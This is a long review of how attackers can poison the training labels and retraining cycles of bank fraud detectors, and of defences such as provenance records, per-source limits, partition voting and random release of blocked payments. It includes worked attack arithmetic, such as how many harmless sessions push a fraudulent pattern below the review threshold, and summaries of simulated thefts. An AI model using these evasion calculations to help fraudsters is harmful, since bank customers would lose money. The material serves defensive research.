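| 90% | 30% | 33% | 36% |

The blocked payments seem to have contained useful information, but the advantage of using them was uneven. At the 90% level, the system trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months. The fraud labels came from chargebacks, so the test probably could not measure how either system would handle payments that eBay had blocked. It also counted only chargebacks known by 1 September, one to two months after July's payments were made. If eBay's reports arrive as slowly as Ant's, a substantial share of July's fraud was still missing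 from the labels. Qu and colleagues warn against treating the estimates for blocked payments as true labels.

Tan and colleagues tested a system at Coinbase that gave each payment a risk level from 1 to 5 and blocked levels 4 and 5. The system used the outcomes of level-3 payments, which it had allowed, to estimate which level-4 payments it could safely release. The researchers tested it by replaying payments whose true labels were known, so they could check how well this substitute worked. The system's recall was 12.3 percentage points higher than a conventional model's with the substitute and 15.0 points higher with the true labels. The replay included only 813 frauds.

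Selection also affects analysts' labels, since analysts mostly examine what the detector flags. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong characteristics of fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured a similar effect in the 2014–15 data. A model trained only on analysts' labels was good at choosing the day's most suspicious cards, and 73% of its alerts were frauds. But it ranked transactions as a whole less accurately than a model trained on all the older labels, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.94. Banks can learn more about the cases that selection hides by approving a small random sample of payments they would otherwise block, though this lets some fraud through.

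### Making fraud look safe

An attacker can use these weaknesses to make a fraudulent pattern look safe. In an invented example, a bank's records contain 1,000 legitimate and 100 fraudulent sessions that combine a particular phone model, a particular mobile network and a new payee. The bank sends any pattern with a fraud rate of at least 8% for review. The attacker then adds 400 harmless matching sessions, perhaps small transfers between accounts they control.

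| | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| After 400 harmless sessions | 1,400 | 100 | 6.7% |

The bank stops reviewing the pattern, and the attacker can use it for fraud. The 400 sessions were correctly labeled as harmless, so checking each label more carefully would not reveal the attack. In this example, 151 added sessions would have been enough to make the bank stop reviewing the pattern.

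Lunghi and colleagues' doubts about poisoning a large bank's data carry less weight here, because the attacker does not need to change the bank's overall fraud rate. The 400 sessions might be a tiny fraction of a day's traffic, but they make up more than a quarter of the records for this pattern. A real model weighs many overlapping patterns, so the effect would be harder to predict than in the table.

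Criminals already run some harmless sessions to "pre-warm" accounts for sale. If the bank trains its fraud detector on those sessions, the detector may also rate similar accounts as safer.

Label delay can have the same effect without any attacker. With delays like Ant's, the bank would know of only about 66 of the 100 frauds after 30 days. The pattern's apparent fraud rate would be 6.0%, below the review threshold. It would reach 7.8% after 60 days and would not rise above 8% until after about 90 days. An attacker who knew when the bank retrained its model could commit fraud shortly before then, so that few victims would have time to report it.

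### Making honest customers look dangerous

An attacker can also make a legitimate pattern look dangerous. Suppose another pattern, common among honest customers, has 1,000 legitimate sessions and 20 frauds, a fraud rate of 2.0%. Adding 67 sessions labeled as fraud would raise the rate to 8.0% and trigger a review. This takes fewer sessions than hiding the fraudulent pattern, because each added fraud label has a large effect where fraud is rare.

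If the bank counts blocks or failed challenges as fraud, the attacker can generate fraud labels without stealing anything. They could copy a popular device fingerprint and make login attempts that are certain to fail. The labels might be correct, since the attempts are hostile, but the next model could start challenging or blocking honest customers whose devices have the same fingerprint. Ordinary fraudsters might cause similar harm unintentionally because, as Wu and colleagues found, hostile and benign traffic at banks share many fingerprints.

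The false alarms may then lead staff to discard a useful signal. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues report that investigators remove rules that raise too many false alerts, and may ignore further alerts from a model that does the same. An attacker could exploit this by creating many harmless sessions that trigger the signal. In the 400-session example, analysts who checked every session would find fraud in one of every 15 instead of one of every 11, and might decide the pattern was no longer worth checking.

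Computer-security teams have a similar problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes systems that adjust thresholds or suppress similar alerts when analysts mark an alert as false. It says the field still lacks a formal, auditable way to do this without creating blind spots that an attacker controls.

None of these studies documents a criminal deliberately changing a bank's labels in either direction, though researchers have tried it in experiments. A real case could be hard to recognise because ordinary events can look similar. A newly released phone brings hundreds of harmless sessions with a pattern the bank has rarely seen, and a wave of ordinary fraud can make that phone look dangerous.

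## Measured poisoning attacks on retrained detectors

Poisoning is easier to study in a simulation than in a real bank because researchers know which simulated payments are fraudulent. In the 2023 paper *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated thieves who kept stealing from the same customers while the bank retrained its detector on the thefts it had missed. The researchers believed this was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

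### From missed fraud to training example

The attack starts with evasion, much as in Carminati and colleagues' study. The attacker plans a payment that resembles the victim's past ones and tests it on a surrogate model. If the model flags the payment, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the sum is too small to be worth stealing. If the model does not flag the payment, the attacker submits it to the bank.

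If the bank's detector flags one of the attacker's payments, the bank puts the account on hold and the attacker loses that victim. Otherwise, the bank records the payment as legitimate. The fraud then becomes part of the customer's history, from which the bank calculates features such as the average payment over 30 days, so a larger payment looks less unusual. It also enters the training data with the wrong label. After the next retraining, the attacker tries larger and more frequent payments.

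The simulated bank's detector used about 476,000 transfers that 58,500 customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. Frauds made up about 1% of the data, and nearly all of them were synthetic. The attacker's surrogate used the same bank's transfers from 2012–13, except in the white-box tests, where the attacker had an exact copy of the detector. A black-box attacker did not know the detector's features, model or retraining schedule, while a gray-box attacker knew the features and the schedule.

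Paladini and colleagues tested three ways of increasing the thefts. A greedy attacker raised the amounts by 175% and the number of payments by 25% in each round. A conservative attacker raised the amounts by 75% and the number of payments by 40%, and a medium strategy fell in between. Each attack lasted two months and targeted 30 randomly chosen victims. The bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks and gave recent payments more weight.

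The six detectors included a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates frauds from legitimate payments. Another combined a random forest with a neural network that detects unusual payments, and used active learning, in which a model chooses cases for people to label. Before the attack, the detectors caught 90% to 94% of ordinary frauds but also flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate payments. Few banks could tolerate so many false alarms, and a bank that raised its threshold to reduce them would probably also miss more of the attacker's payments.

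### Thefts with and without full knowledge

The next table combines the black-box and gray-box results for all three strategies when the detector is retrained every two weeks. Each amount is the total stolen from the 30 victims, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | Money stolen | Victims for whom the bank flagged a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €41,995–€105,473 | 84–91% |
| Active learning | €46,622–€62,549 | 83–90% |
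| XGBoost | €117,235–€264,530 | 62–77% |
| Support vector machine | €187,034–€349,876 | 57–67% |
| Logistic regression | €188,065–€388,342 | 53–70% |
| Neural network | €217,882–€310,000 | 54–80% |

Paladini and colleagues summarise the detection rates as 55% to 91%, although the lowest individual result was 53%. These rates are the share of victims for whom the bank detected fraud, often only after the attacker had stolen from the account. The median time before detection ranged from less than three days to 16 days. The average amount stolen per victim, across all 30 victims, ranged from €1,400 to €12,900.

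Knowing the features and schedule gave the attacker no consistent advantage, as Carminati and colleagues had found for evasion. Full knowledge made a large difference, and the white-box attacker was never detected and stole up to €1,029,231. Even then, the random forest limited the damage, with the attacker's copy approving only about 2% of the planned payments, compared with 18% to 29% for the support vector machine.

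The study doesn't establish how much of this money was stolen because of poisoning. Paladini and colleagues did not run the same attacks against a detector that never retrained, so the totals include thefts that would have succeeded anyway. The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week in the limited-knowledge tests, but the attacker had planned to steal more each time. Changes in the customers' payment histories could also explain the growth, because they would affect the features even if the model stayed the same.

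Retraining weekly or every two weeks generally gave similar results, but a white-box attacker stole almost twice as much from customers protected by the neural network when the network was retrained weekly. Attackers who knew the schedule also acted more often when retraining was more frequent, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the poisoned data.

In a master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), Ventura tested a stronger version of the attack. It combined several models into one surrogate and let the attacker change more of a rejected payment, including its network address. Each attack had 15 victims and lasted up to eight weeks. When the attacker had gray-box knowledge, the detection rate was between 0% and 50%.

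In Ventura's results, a cautious white-box attacker could steal between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which looked more suspicious. Increasing the size of payments worked better than increasing their number.

### When a victim notices

Paladini and colleagues assume that the bank protects a victim only if its detector flags a fraud. Their reason is that bank staff usually review only flagged payments. But real customers also check their accounts, and in this simulation none ever reports a theft, so the missed frauds keep their false labels for the whole two months.

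At a real bank, one complaint could end the attack on that customer and lead investigators to relabel the earlier thefts as fraud. The next version of the detector would then be trained on correctly labelled examples of the frauds the old one missed.

The attacker would still benefit from the delay before the first complaint. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone notices, and that the evidence of damage is then hidden in the labels the bank would use to look for it. With delays as long as Ant International's, a detector retrained every two weeks would train on many of the early frauds before anyone reported them. But most reports of those frauds would arrive within two months, so the poisoning would be harder to sustain for the full attack.

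These delays come from a different kind of payment firm, and bank customers may notice a missing €1,000 sooner. The simulated thefts are best read as an estimate for victims who don't check their accounts or don't complain. Paladini and colleagues did not test how much smaller the losses would be with realistic reporting.

### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence that prepares the detector before an attack. It turns legitimate payments into artificial frauds in four steps:

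1. The bank trains its detector as usual.
2. It selects random recent payments and keeps their amounts and times, but changes details such as the payee, network address and session number.
3. It runs the altered payments through the detector and keeps those that the detector wrongly considers legitimate.
4. It puts these in place of the originals, labels them as fraud, and trains the detector again.

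An attacker can choose an ordinary amount and time, but the money has to go to a different account, and the connection often comes from a different network. The artificial frauds train the detector to use these differences. To imitate repeated thefts, the method also creates several frauds against the same customer, some of which reuse the payee or connection from an earlier one.

The share of artificial examples ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the support vector machine. The next table gives the results against the same black-box and gray-box attacks as before.

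| Detector | Money stolen with the defence | Change in losses |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €0–€3,270 | −98% to −100% |
| Random forest | €0–€30,054 | −72% to −100% |
| Support vector machine | €1,024–€96,294 | −68% to −99.5% |
| Logistic regression | €28,696–€123,942 | −48% to −88% |
| Neural network | €21,607–€164,229 | −45% to −92% |
| Active learning | €17,725–€61,491 | −71% to +32% |

The defence reduced losses by at least 44.75% for five of the six detectors. The exception was active learning, whose losses against a conservative black-box attacker rose with the defence from €46,622 to €61,491, or by 31.89%. The paper's introduction describes a reduction of 31.89% to 95.55% in the less favourable cases, but the detailed results show that the 31.89% was an increase. With weekly retraining, active learning's losses rose by as much as 38.70%.

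The defence stopped many attacks at the start. The median time before detection fell to between two and five days, and attackers could keep stealing from fewer victims. But the defence worked less well once a first fraud had succeeded. In one test with the support vector machine, the average weekly growth in thefts rose from 105% to 204%, although the total stolen fell by 91%. The improvement therefore came mainly from preventing evasion, which also kept poisoned payments out of the training data.

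An attacker with full knowledge could still avoid detection, but the defence reduced the losses by 18% to 84%. Two other defences, one that removed unusual training examples and one borrowed from image recognition, gave no consistent benefit. The frauds imitated the victims' normal payments, so they did not look unusual.

False positives increased by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. If a detector flagged 5% of legitimate payments before the defence, the largest increase would raise this to about 9%, adding about 41,000 false alarms per million legitimate payments. A bank might accept this if an alert led only to a quick confirmation in its app, but it could not investigate each alert by hand.

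### Can a few payments matter at a large bank?

Lunghi and colleagues thought poisoning impractical because fraudsters could not add enough payments to affect a large production system. In the limited-knowledge tests by Paladini and colleagues, undetected frauds made up only about 0.011% to 0.024% of all transactions, or 55 to 114 payments. The two studies are partly about different things, so this result is weaker evidence against Lunghi and colleagues than it may seem.

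About 100 false labels are unlikely to weaken a detector for everyone, because it learned its patterns from hundreds of thousands of payments. The dataset contained roughly 4,850 ordinary frauds, and a detector with 92% recall would miss about 390 of them. If the bank never learned of those misses, they would add more false labels to its data than the attack did. Paladini and colleagues measured thefts from the chosen victims and did not report whether the poisoned detectors became worse at protecting other customers.

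A single customer's history is much easier to change. Suppose a customer made ten payments last month that averaged €60, and a thief then makes two €200 payments that the bank doesn't detect. The customer's average rises from €60 to about €83. The size of the bank doesn't affect this increase, because the calculation uses only this customer's payments.

A rare pattern shared by many customers falls in between. Suppose the pattern has *n* records, of which *F* are fraudulent, and the bank reviews it when the fraud rate is at least *τ*. To avoid review, an attacker has to add *m* harmless records such that

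$$\frac{F}{n+m} < \tau, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > \frac{F}{\tau} - n$$

The bank's total number of payments does not appear in the formula. In the earlier example, with 1,100 records, 100 frauds and a threshold of 8%, the attacker needed 151 harmless sessions. A bank with ten times as many customers might have ten times as many records of the same pattern, and the attacker would then need about 1,500 sessions. The attacker could look for a rarer pattern instead, but the detector has to be able to learn something specific about that pattern, and many models avoid basing decisions on only a handful of examples.

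Retraining on recent data can reduce the number further, as Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge. The effect was modest in the detectors that Paladini and colleagues used. They multiplied the influence of each payment by

$$w = e^{-t/4380}$$

where *t* is its age in hours. A payment from a week ago had a weight of 0.96 and one from five months ago had a weight of 0.43, so the new payment counted only a little more than twice as much. A bank that trained only on the past week would be easier to influence.

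Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker added a few malicious examples at each round of retraining. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds and 0.73% after ten, but reached 30% after 15. This suggests that a model can appear stable before it fails. The data were artificial and had only two features, so the experiment provides little evidence of how many payments an attacker would need at a bank.

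Lunghi and colleagues are therefore probably right about a general attack on a large bank's model, at least when the attacker has no access to its training data. Their argument is weaker for attacks on particular customers or rare signals. Paladini and colleagues provide evidence that attackers can keep stealing from a small group of customers while the detector retrains, but not that the thefts required poisoning.

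### Profiles that learn from each login

A behavioural profile that updates itself is a natural target for gradual poisoning because it may learn from only one person's sessions. Suppose a bank stores a customer's average typing gap, *μ*, and updates it after each accepted login with a new average gap of *x*:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.9\mu + 0.1x$$

The customer usually leaves 0.40 seconds between keys, and the bank accepts any gap within 0.10 seconds of the stored average. An impostor normally leaves 0.80 seconds. By leaving gaps 0.10 seconds longer than the stored average, the impostor can raise that average by 0.01 seconds per login. After 30 logins it would reach 0.70 seconds, and the bank would accept the impostor's normal typing.

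The real customer's logins make this harder. If the customer's and impostor's logins alternate, the average gets no higher than 0.50 seconds, because each genuine login lowers it again. If the impostor logs in more often, the average can pass 0.50, but the bank then starts to reject the real customer, who may complain. The attack is therefore easier on an account that its owner rarely uses.

A system that stores several examples of each user may be more vulnerable, because it can learn to accept an impostor without rejecting the owner. In *Biometric Backdoors* (2020), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic tested this on face recognition by presenting the system with a series of faces that gradually bridged the difference between the attacker and the victim. When the attacker knew which recognition network the system used, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to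 add a face. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in about 15%.

That evidence comes from biometric login systems, not bank fraud detectors. A bank's typing profile would have different errors, and the bank would also check the device and the payment. But the attack does not depend on the bank's total traffic, so production volume does not protect against it.

### Misleading the source of the labels

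Malware labels are a closer parallel to a bank's labels, because developers of malware detectors often rely on antivirus programs to decide which training files are malicious. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that small changes to a file could reverse an antivirus verdict while barely changing the features that a machine-learning detector used. A detector trained on the changed file would then learn the wrong label for features nearly the same as the original file's.

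The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless files as targets. They created altered versions of these files, had 13 antivirus programs label them, and added them to the training data of eight detectors. On average, the retrained detectors misclassified 92.08% of the original targets. Their F1 score on other files fell only from 97.43% to 97.37%.

In this attack, the poisoned files for all 60 targets together made up 3.711% of the training data, more than 150 times the highest share in the limited-knowledge bank tests. The abstract emphasises the rate per target, which was only 0.06%. With 0.22% of the data poisoned, the attack still succeeded for 56.25% of the targets.

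Yang and colleagues assumed that developers would collect the altered files for training. In a smaller test on VirusTotal, a service that combines verdicts from many antivirus programs, changes to harmless files raised the average number of malicious verdicts from 0 to 25.9, which would be enough for many developers to label them as malware. Altered malware still received an average of 29.43 malicious verdicts, down from 52.40, so the changes did not make it look harmless to the service as a whole.

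The study suggests that poisoning can affect selected cases while overall performance stays almost the same. A bank that monitored only its detector's average accuracy could miss such an attack. But fraudsters can't usually test a bank's labelling process as freely as someone can submit files to an antivirus program, and a bank may correct a label when a customer complains.

### The insurance-fraud result

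Zeng and colleagues repeat a result from *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), in which flipping 5% of the labels cut an insurance-fraud detector's recall from 88% to 47%. Precision also fell, from 79% to 38%. The detector was a random forest trained on a dataset of one million insurance claims.

The paper states in one passage that the researchers flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another that they flipped 5% of the fraud labels. Judging by the reported precision, recall and false positive rate before the attack, about 2% of the claims were fraudulent. Flipping only fraud labels would therefore change about 1,000 records out of a million, while flipping both kinds would change 50,000. In the second case, the 49,000 honest claims falsely labeled as fraud would outnumber the 19,000 frauds still labeled correctly.

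The results also contradict each other. Kure and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 97.2% to 74.5%, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%. If 2% of claims were fraudulent, the reported recall and false positive rate after the attack would give an accuracy of about 96%. Either at least one of the published figures is wrong, or the researchers calculated them from different data. The fall in recall is therefore weak evidence of how 5% label flipping would affect a fraud detector.

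Even a reliable result would apply mainly to attackers inside the company or with access to its systems, because flipping labels at random requires changing the records of other people's claims. Zeng and colleagues note that label attacks require more access to the data than adding new examples does. A fraudster outside a bank can usually influence labels only for accounts and payments they have used, and reaching 50,000 labels that way would be very expensive. The attacker in the bank simulation needed no access to the labels because the bank itself recorded the missed frauds as legitimate.

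### Attempts against production systems

Elie Bursztein, one of Picasso's developers at Google, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. His account does not establish that the filter became less accurate.

Email users can label a message with one click, and a spammer can do this from many accounts. Most bank customers have no equivalent way to mark a suspicious payment as safe. Opening many bank accounts and building a harmless history on each also costs more than opening email accounts.

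None of the work described here documents a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a production fraud detector through device signals. The bank experiments used payment records with some network and session data, but no device fingerprints or behavioural telemetry. To confirm such a case, a bank would need to retrain the detector without the suspicious sessions and find that it caught frauds the poisoned version had missed. The bank would also need evidence that someone had created those sessions to poison the detector.

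## Protecting labels and retraining from manipulation

Training on artificial frauds, which Paladini and colleagues tested, mainly prevents an attacker's first theft. A bank also needs ways to limit the damage once harmful sessions have got past its detector. It can check the data at several points between the session and the release of a new model, but few of these checks have been tested on fraud detectors.

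| Control | Evidence in the work described here |
|---|---|
| Record where each signal and label came from | Recommended only |
| Wait for reliable labels | Tests of accuracy, but not of resistance to poisoning |
| Quarantine sessions that fail integrity checks | No tests |
| Limit the influence of linked sources | Recommended by a Google researcher, without published results |
| Remove outliers or use robust training | Tests on email, film reviews and numerical predictions, in which careful attacks succeeded |
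| Combine models trained on separate data | A mathematical guarantee and tests on images |
| Release some blocked payments at random | Used at Stripe, with a test of the same method in advertising |
| Check changes before using them | One test on past Coinbase payments |
| Release gradually and roll back if needed | Recommended only |

### Recording sources and waiting for labels

For the 900-euro transfer in the earlier example, the bank would record that the screen size came from the customer's browser, the network address from its own server, and the number of past logins from its database. It would also record which version of the detector scored the payment and what the bank decided. For the label, it needs to record who supplied it, when it arrived and whether anyone changed it. The bank could then distinguish a payment that the customer confirmed from one that nobody complained about,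 and give the confirmed payment more weight in training.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes a cryptographic method for detecting whether someone has altered the training data, the training software, the finished model or the test data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends tracking where data came from and using digital signatures to authenticate trusted revisions, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases best practices for AI data security*.

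These measures would help against an insider who changes labels in the bank's database. They would not stop a fraudster who sends a false screen size, because the signature would only prove that the bank had stored the false value unchanged. The record of sources later helps the bank find every session connected with an attack.

The bank should also give victims time to report fraud before it trains on a label. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, described training a model at the end of December on payments from January to September and validating it on payments from October. This left about 60 days for disputes. With delays like Ant International's, about 14% of the fraud labels for the newest of these payments would still be missing.

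If the bank added confirmed frauds to the training data immediately but held back payments that count as legitimate by default, its most recent data would be almost all fraud, and the model might learn to suspect every customer with a newly released phone. It may be safer to use recent frauds in separate rules until the other labels from the same period are ready.

Waiting for wrong labels to be corrected before retraining should weaken the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulated, but it does not help against an attacker who adds harmless sessions, because those sessions are labeled correctly from the start.

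### Quarantine

If a session has an invalid attestation, an old nonce or a fingerprint with contradictory values, the bank can keep the session out of the training data until it has better evidence, such as the customer confirming the payment on a registered phone. It should not label the session as fraud in the meantime, because honest people with privacy browsers or unusual phones also fail these checks. Pombal and colleagues showed how quickly false positives can increase when a bank treats its own suspicions as confirmed fraud.

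Leaving these sessions in quarantine permanently would also cause errors. If the bank never trained on sessions from the Tor Browser, its model could not learn that some Tor users are honest. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a similar problem in lending. The first training set contained no successful borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model rejected everyone in the group, so it never received the data that would have corrected it.

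The mistake did not show in the lender's own records, where the model had an AUC of 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started with representative data. On a fair sample of all applicants, the first model's AUC was 0.660 and the second's was 0.756. A bank should therefore count how many customers of each kind it has quarantined and try to confirm some of their sessions in another way.

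Quarantine also misses attackers who run harmless sessions on ordinary phones with the bank's real app.

### Limiting linked sources

An attacker who controls a few accounts may create hundreds of sessions. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to each additional example. He bases this advice on Google's work against spam and other abuse, but does not report how much the limits helped.

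In the earlier example, an attacker added 400 harmless sessions to a pattern so that its fraud rate fell below the bank's review threshold of 8%. Suppose the bank can trace the 400 sessions to 20 linked sources, each a group of accounts or devices that one person seems to control. If it keeps no more than five sessions from each source, at most 100 of the 400 remain.

| Training data | Legitimate | Fraudulent | Fraud rate |
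|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |
| All 400 sessions added | 1,400 | 100 | 6.7% |
| Five sessions from each of 20 sources | 1,100 | 100 | 8.3% |

The bank would continue to review the pattern. But if the attacker spread the 400 sessions over 80 sources that the bank could not link, each would contribute five and the limit would remove nothing. The attacker does not even need that many. With *n* records, *F* frauds, a review threshold of *τ* and a limit of *c* sessions per source, the number of unlinked sources *k* has to satisfy

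$$kc > \frac{F}{\tau} - n$$

Here the right-hand side is 150, so 31 sources with five sessions each are enough.

How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the bank can link sources. Device fingerprints are poor for this because Wu and colleagues found that attackers often used a separate fingerprint for each account. Registered hardware keys and verified identities are harder to obtain in large numbers, though a fraudster can rent cloud phones or buy accounts from other people. Payments to the same payee may link accounts that have nothing else in common.

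Some honest customers also appear linked. If 200 of the 1,000 legitimate sessions came from one university's network address and the bank kept only five of them, the fraud rate would rise to 11.0% without any attack. The bank would then review more students unnecessarily.

The bank also has to decide whether to limit fraud labels. Suppose a gang with ten linked devices committed all 100 frauds. Keeping five from each device would leave 50, and with the 100 harmless sessions the fraud rate would be only 4.3%. But without a limit, an attacker could use fraud labels to make an honest pattern look dangerous. The bank could compromise by limiting labels from failed challenges, which anyone can cause, while keeping all frauds in which a customer lost money.

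### Outliers and robust training

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of data poisoning, distinguishes data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training, from robust training, which limits how much malicious examples can influence the model. Many methods of both kinds assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones.

Suppose a bank has 100 payments that average €60, with a standard deviation of €20, and removes any payment more than three standard deviations above the average. An attacker could raise the average to €70 with one payment of €1,070, but the bank would remove it. The attacker could instead make 25 payments of €110, which are below the limit of €120. These also raise the average to €70 and increase the standard deviation to about €27. If the bank recalculates its limit from the new data, it will accept payments of up to €150.

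Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, showed that adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The attacks evaded defences based on an example's distance from its neighbours, the model's error on it and its effect on the main patterns in the data. Many earlier attacks had failed against the same defences because their designers had not tried to avoid detection.

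Later defences have not solved the problem. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes existing methods as too slow, too damaging to accuracy or effective against only some attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey from March 2026, still describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label attacks and stealthy backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer.

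*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) examines a poisoning attack on models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. The attack was designed to increase the model's error while keeping the poisoned examples close to the clean data. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the balance between these goals, with 1 giving no weight to avoiding detection.

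They tested three established defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances:

- TRIM repeatedly looks for the part of the training data that the model fits best, and trains on that part.
- Huber regression reduces the influence of examples with large errors.
- SEVER removes examples that pull the model strongly in an unusual direction.

At a setting of 0.1, where the attack gave most weight to avoiding detection, most of the defences made predictions worse than having no defence at all. They removed useful clean examples and left much of the poison. This attack did less damage to an undefended model than the more conspicuous versions, so the attacker needed more poisoned examples to do the same damage.

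The defences also failed when too much of the data was poisoned. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points when they made up about 24% of the data, even though the researchers had given it the number of poisoned points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the poison had distorted the model so much that clean examples had larger errors than poisoned ones, so TRIM removed the clean examples instead.

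The BayesClean defence estimates how uncertain each prediction is and rejects examples that fall outside a range around the prediction. Poisoned data that disagrees with the clean data makes the model less certain, and the method takes this into account. BayesClean works without an estimate of how much poison to expect. It generally did better than the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, but its advantage was smaller with less poison. Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models.

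A fraudster is unlikely to control a fifth of a bank's training data. The attacker in the regression study also knew the training data and could choose both the features and the labels. The exact results are therefore a poor guide to a bank's losses, but the reason for the failures applies to fraud detection. The 400 harmless sessions in the earlier example are real and correctly labelled, so a method that looks for abnormal examples has no basis for removing them.

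### Voting among separate models

Another approach is to limit how many models poisoned records can affect once they enter the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed calculation on each record determines its part, so adding one record cannot move the others. The models classify each new case by majority vote.

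Adding or removing one training record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If an odd number of models choose between fraud and legitimate, with *a* votes for the winner and *b* for the loser, the decision is certain to survive any

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{a-b}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 71 of 101 models classify a payment as fraud and 30 classify it as legitimate. The difference is 41, so ρ is 20. Even if 20 poisoned records each reversed a different model's vote, fraud would still win by 51 to 50. With 21, the attacker might be able to change the decision, but success would require every poisoned record to reverse a vote.

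The guarantee would not cover the 400 harmless sessions if they were spread among all 101 models. But the bank could put all records from the same linked source into the same part. If the 400 sessions came from 20 linked sources, they could then reach at most 20 models, and the example payment would still be classified as fraud. Grouping records this way also helps with features based on account history, because one payment can change the averages in a customer's later records. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and like the influence limit, it would fail if the bank could not link the sources.

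Levine and Feizi tested their method on images. For at least half of the handwritten digits in one test set, they could guarantee that the model would still decide correctly even if an attacker added more than 500 training images. For a harder set of small photographs, the guarantee covered only nine added images.

Fraud data might be harder still because each model would have so few frauds to learn from. If a bank divided a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, among 101 models, each would get about ten frauds. Using fewer models would give each one more data but would also reduce the number of votes and the largest possible guarantee.

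*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs *n* clean examples to get a case right, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is correct, voting comes close to the best possible protection, provided that the individual models learn as efficiently as possible. Patterns that take many examples to learn would also be inherently easier to poison.

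The guarantee covers changes to the training data only. A fraudster can still evade the models by altering the payment being scored.

### Releasing blocked payments at random

All these methods work on payments whose outcomes the bank can observe. The bank can learn about payments it would otherwise block by approving a small random share of them and waiting for the results. Manapat explained how Stripe used this method to evaluate and train its fraud models.

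In his example, a detector flags 100,000 payments to be blocked, but the company releases 5% of them at random. Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 are fraudulent. Each one represents 20 flagged payments, so the company estimates 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. If it also finds 10,000 frauds among the payments it approved normally, the detector's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

The same correction works when the chance of release varies. A payment released with probability *p* gets a weight of

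$$w = \frac{1}{p}$$

both in training and in evaluation. Manapat recommended releasing more payments with scores just above the blocking threshold, where the detector is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This saves money, but can make the estimates unstable. If a payment has a one in 10,000 chance of release, it gets a weight of 10,000 when the company does release it. Stripe's estimates of precision and recall jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day period they covered.

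Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 payments and releases 1% of them. If 60% of the 100 released payments are fraudulent and each costs €80, the bank loses €4,800, while 40 honest customers complete their payments. With 100 results, its estimate of the fraud rate among blocked payments has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Halving that margin would require 400 releases and cost €19,200.

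*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) supports the method with evidence from online advertising. An advertising system randomly varied the thresholds that determined which ads appeared most prominently. The researchers used weighting to predict what would happen if the thresholds were about 18% lower, and the predictions closely matched a live test. But they assumed that users and advertisers would not change their behaviour in response, an assumption that may not hold for fraudsters.

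A fraudster who knew about the 1% release rate would gain an average of €0.80 from each attempted payment of €80, much less than the $5 to $20 that Manapat gave as the price of a stolen card number in 2018. But if the fraudster could retry with the same card and the bank made a new random choice each time, they would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Larger payments would also be more tempting, since a 1% chance of stealing €15,000 is worth €150 on average.

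The bank can make one random choice for the whole session and apply it to every retry. Manapat recommended this because repeated attempts by the same person are not statistically independent. The bank could also apply the choice to linked accounts and limit the total amount it releases. With that limit, it would learn little about very large frauds but could avoid the largest losses.

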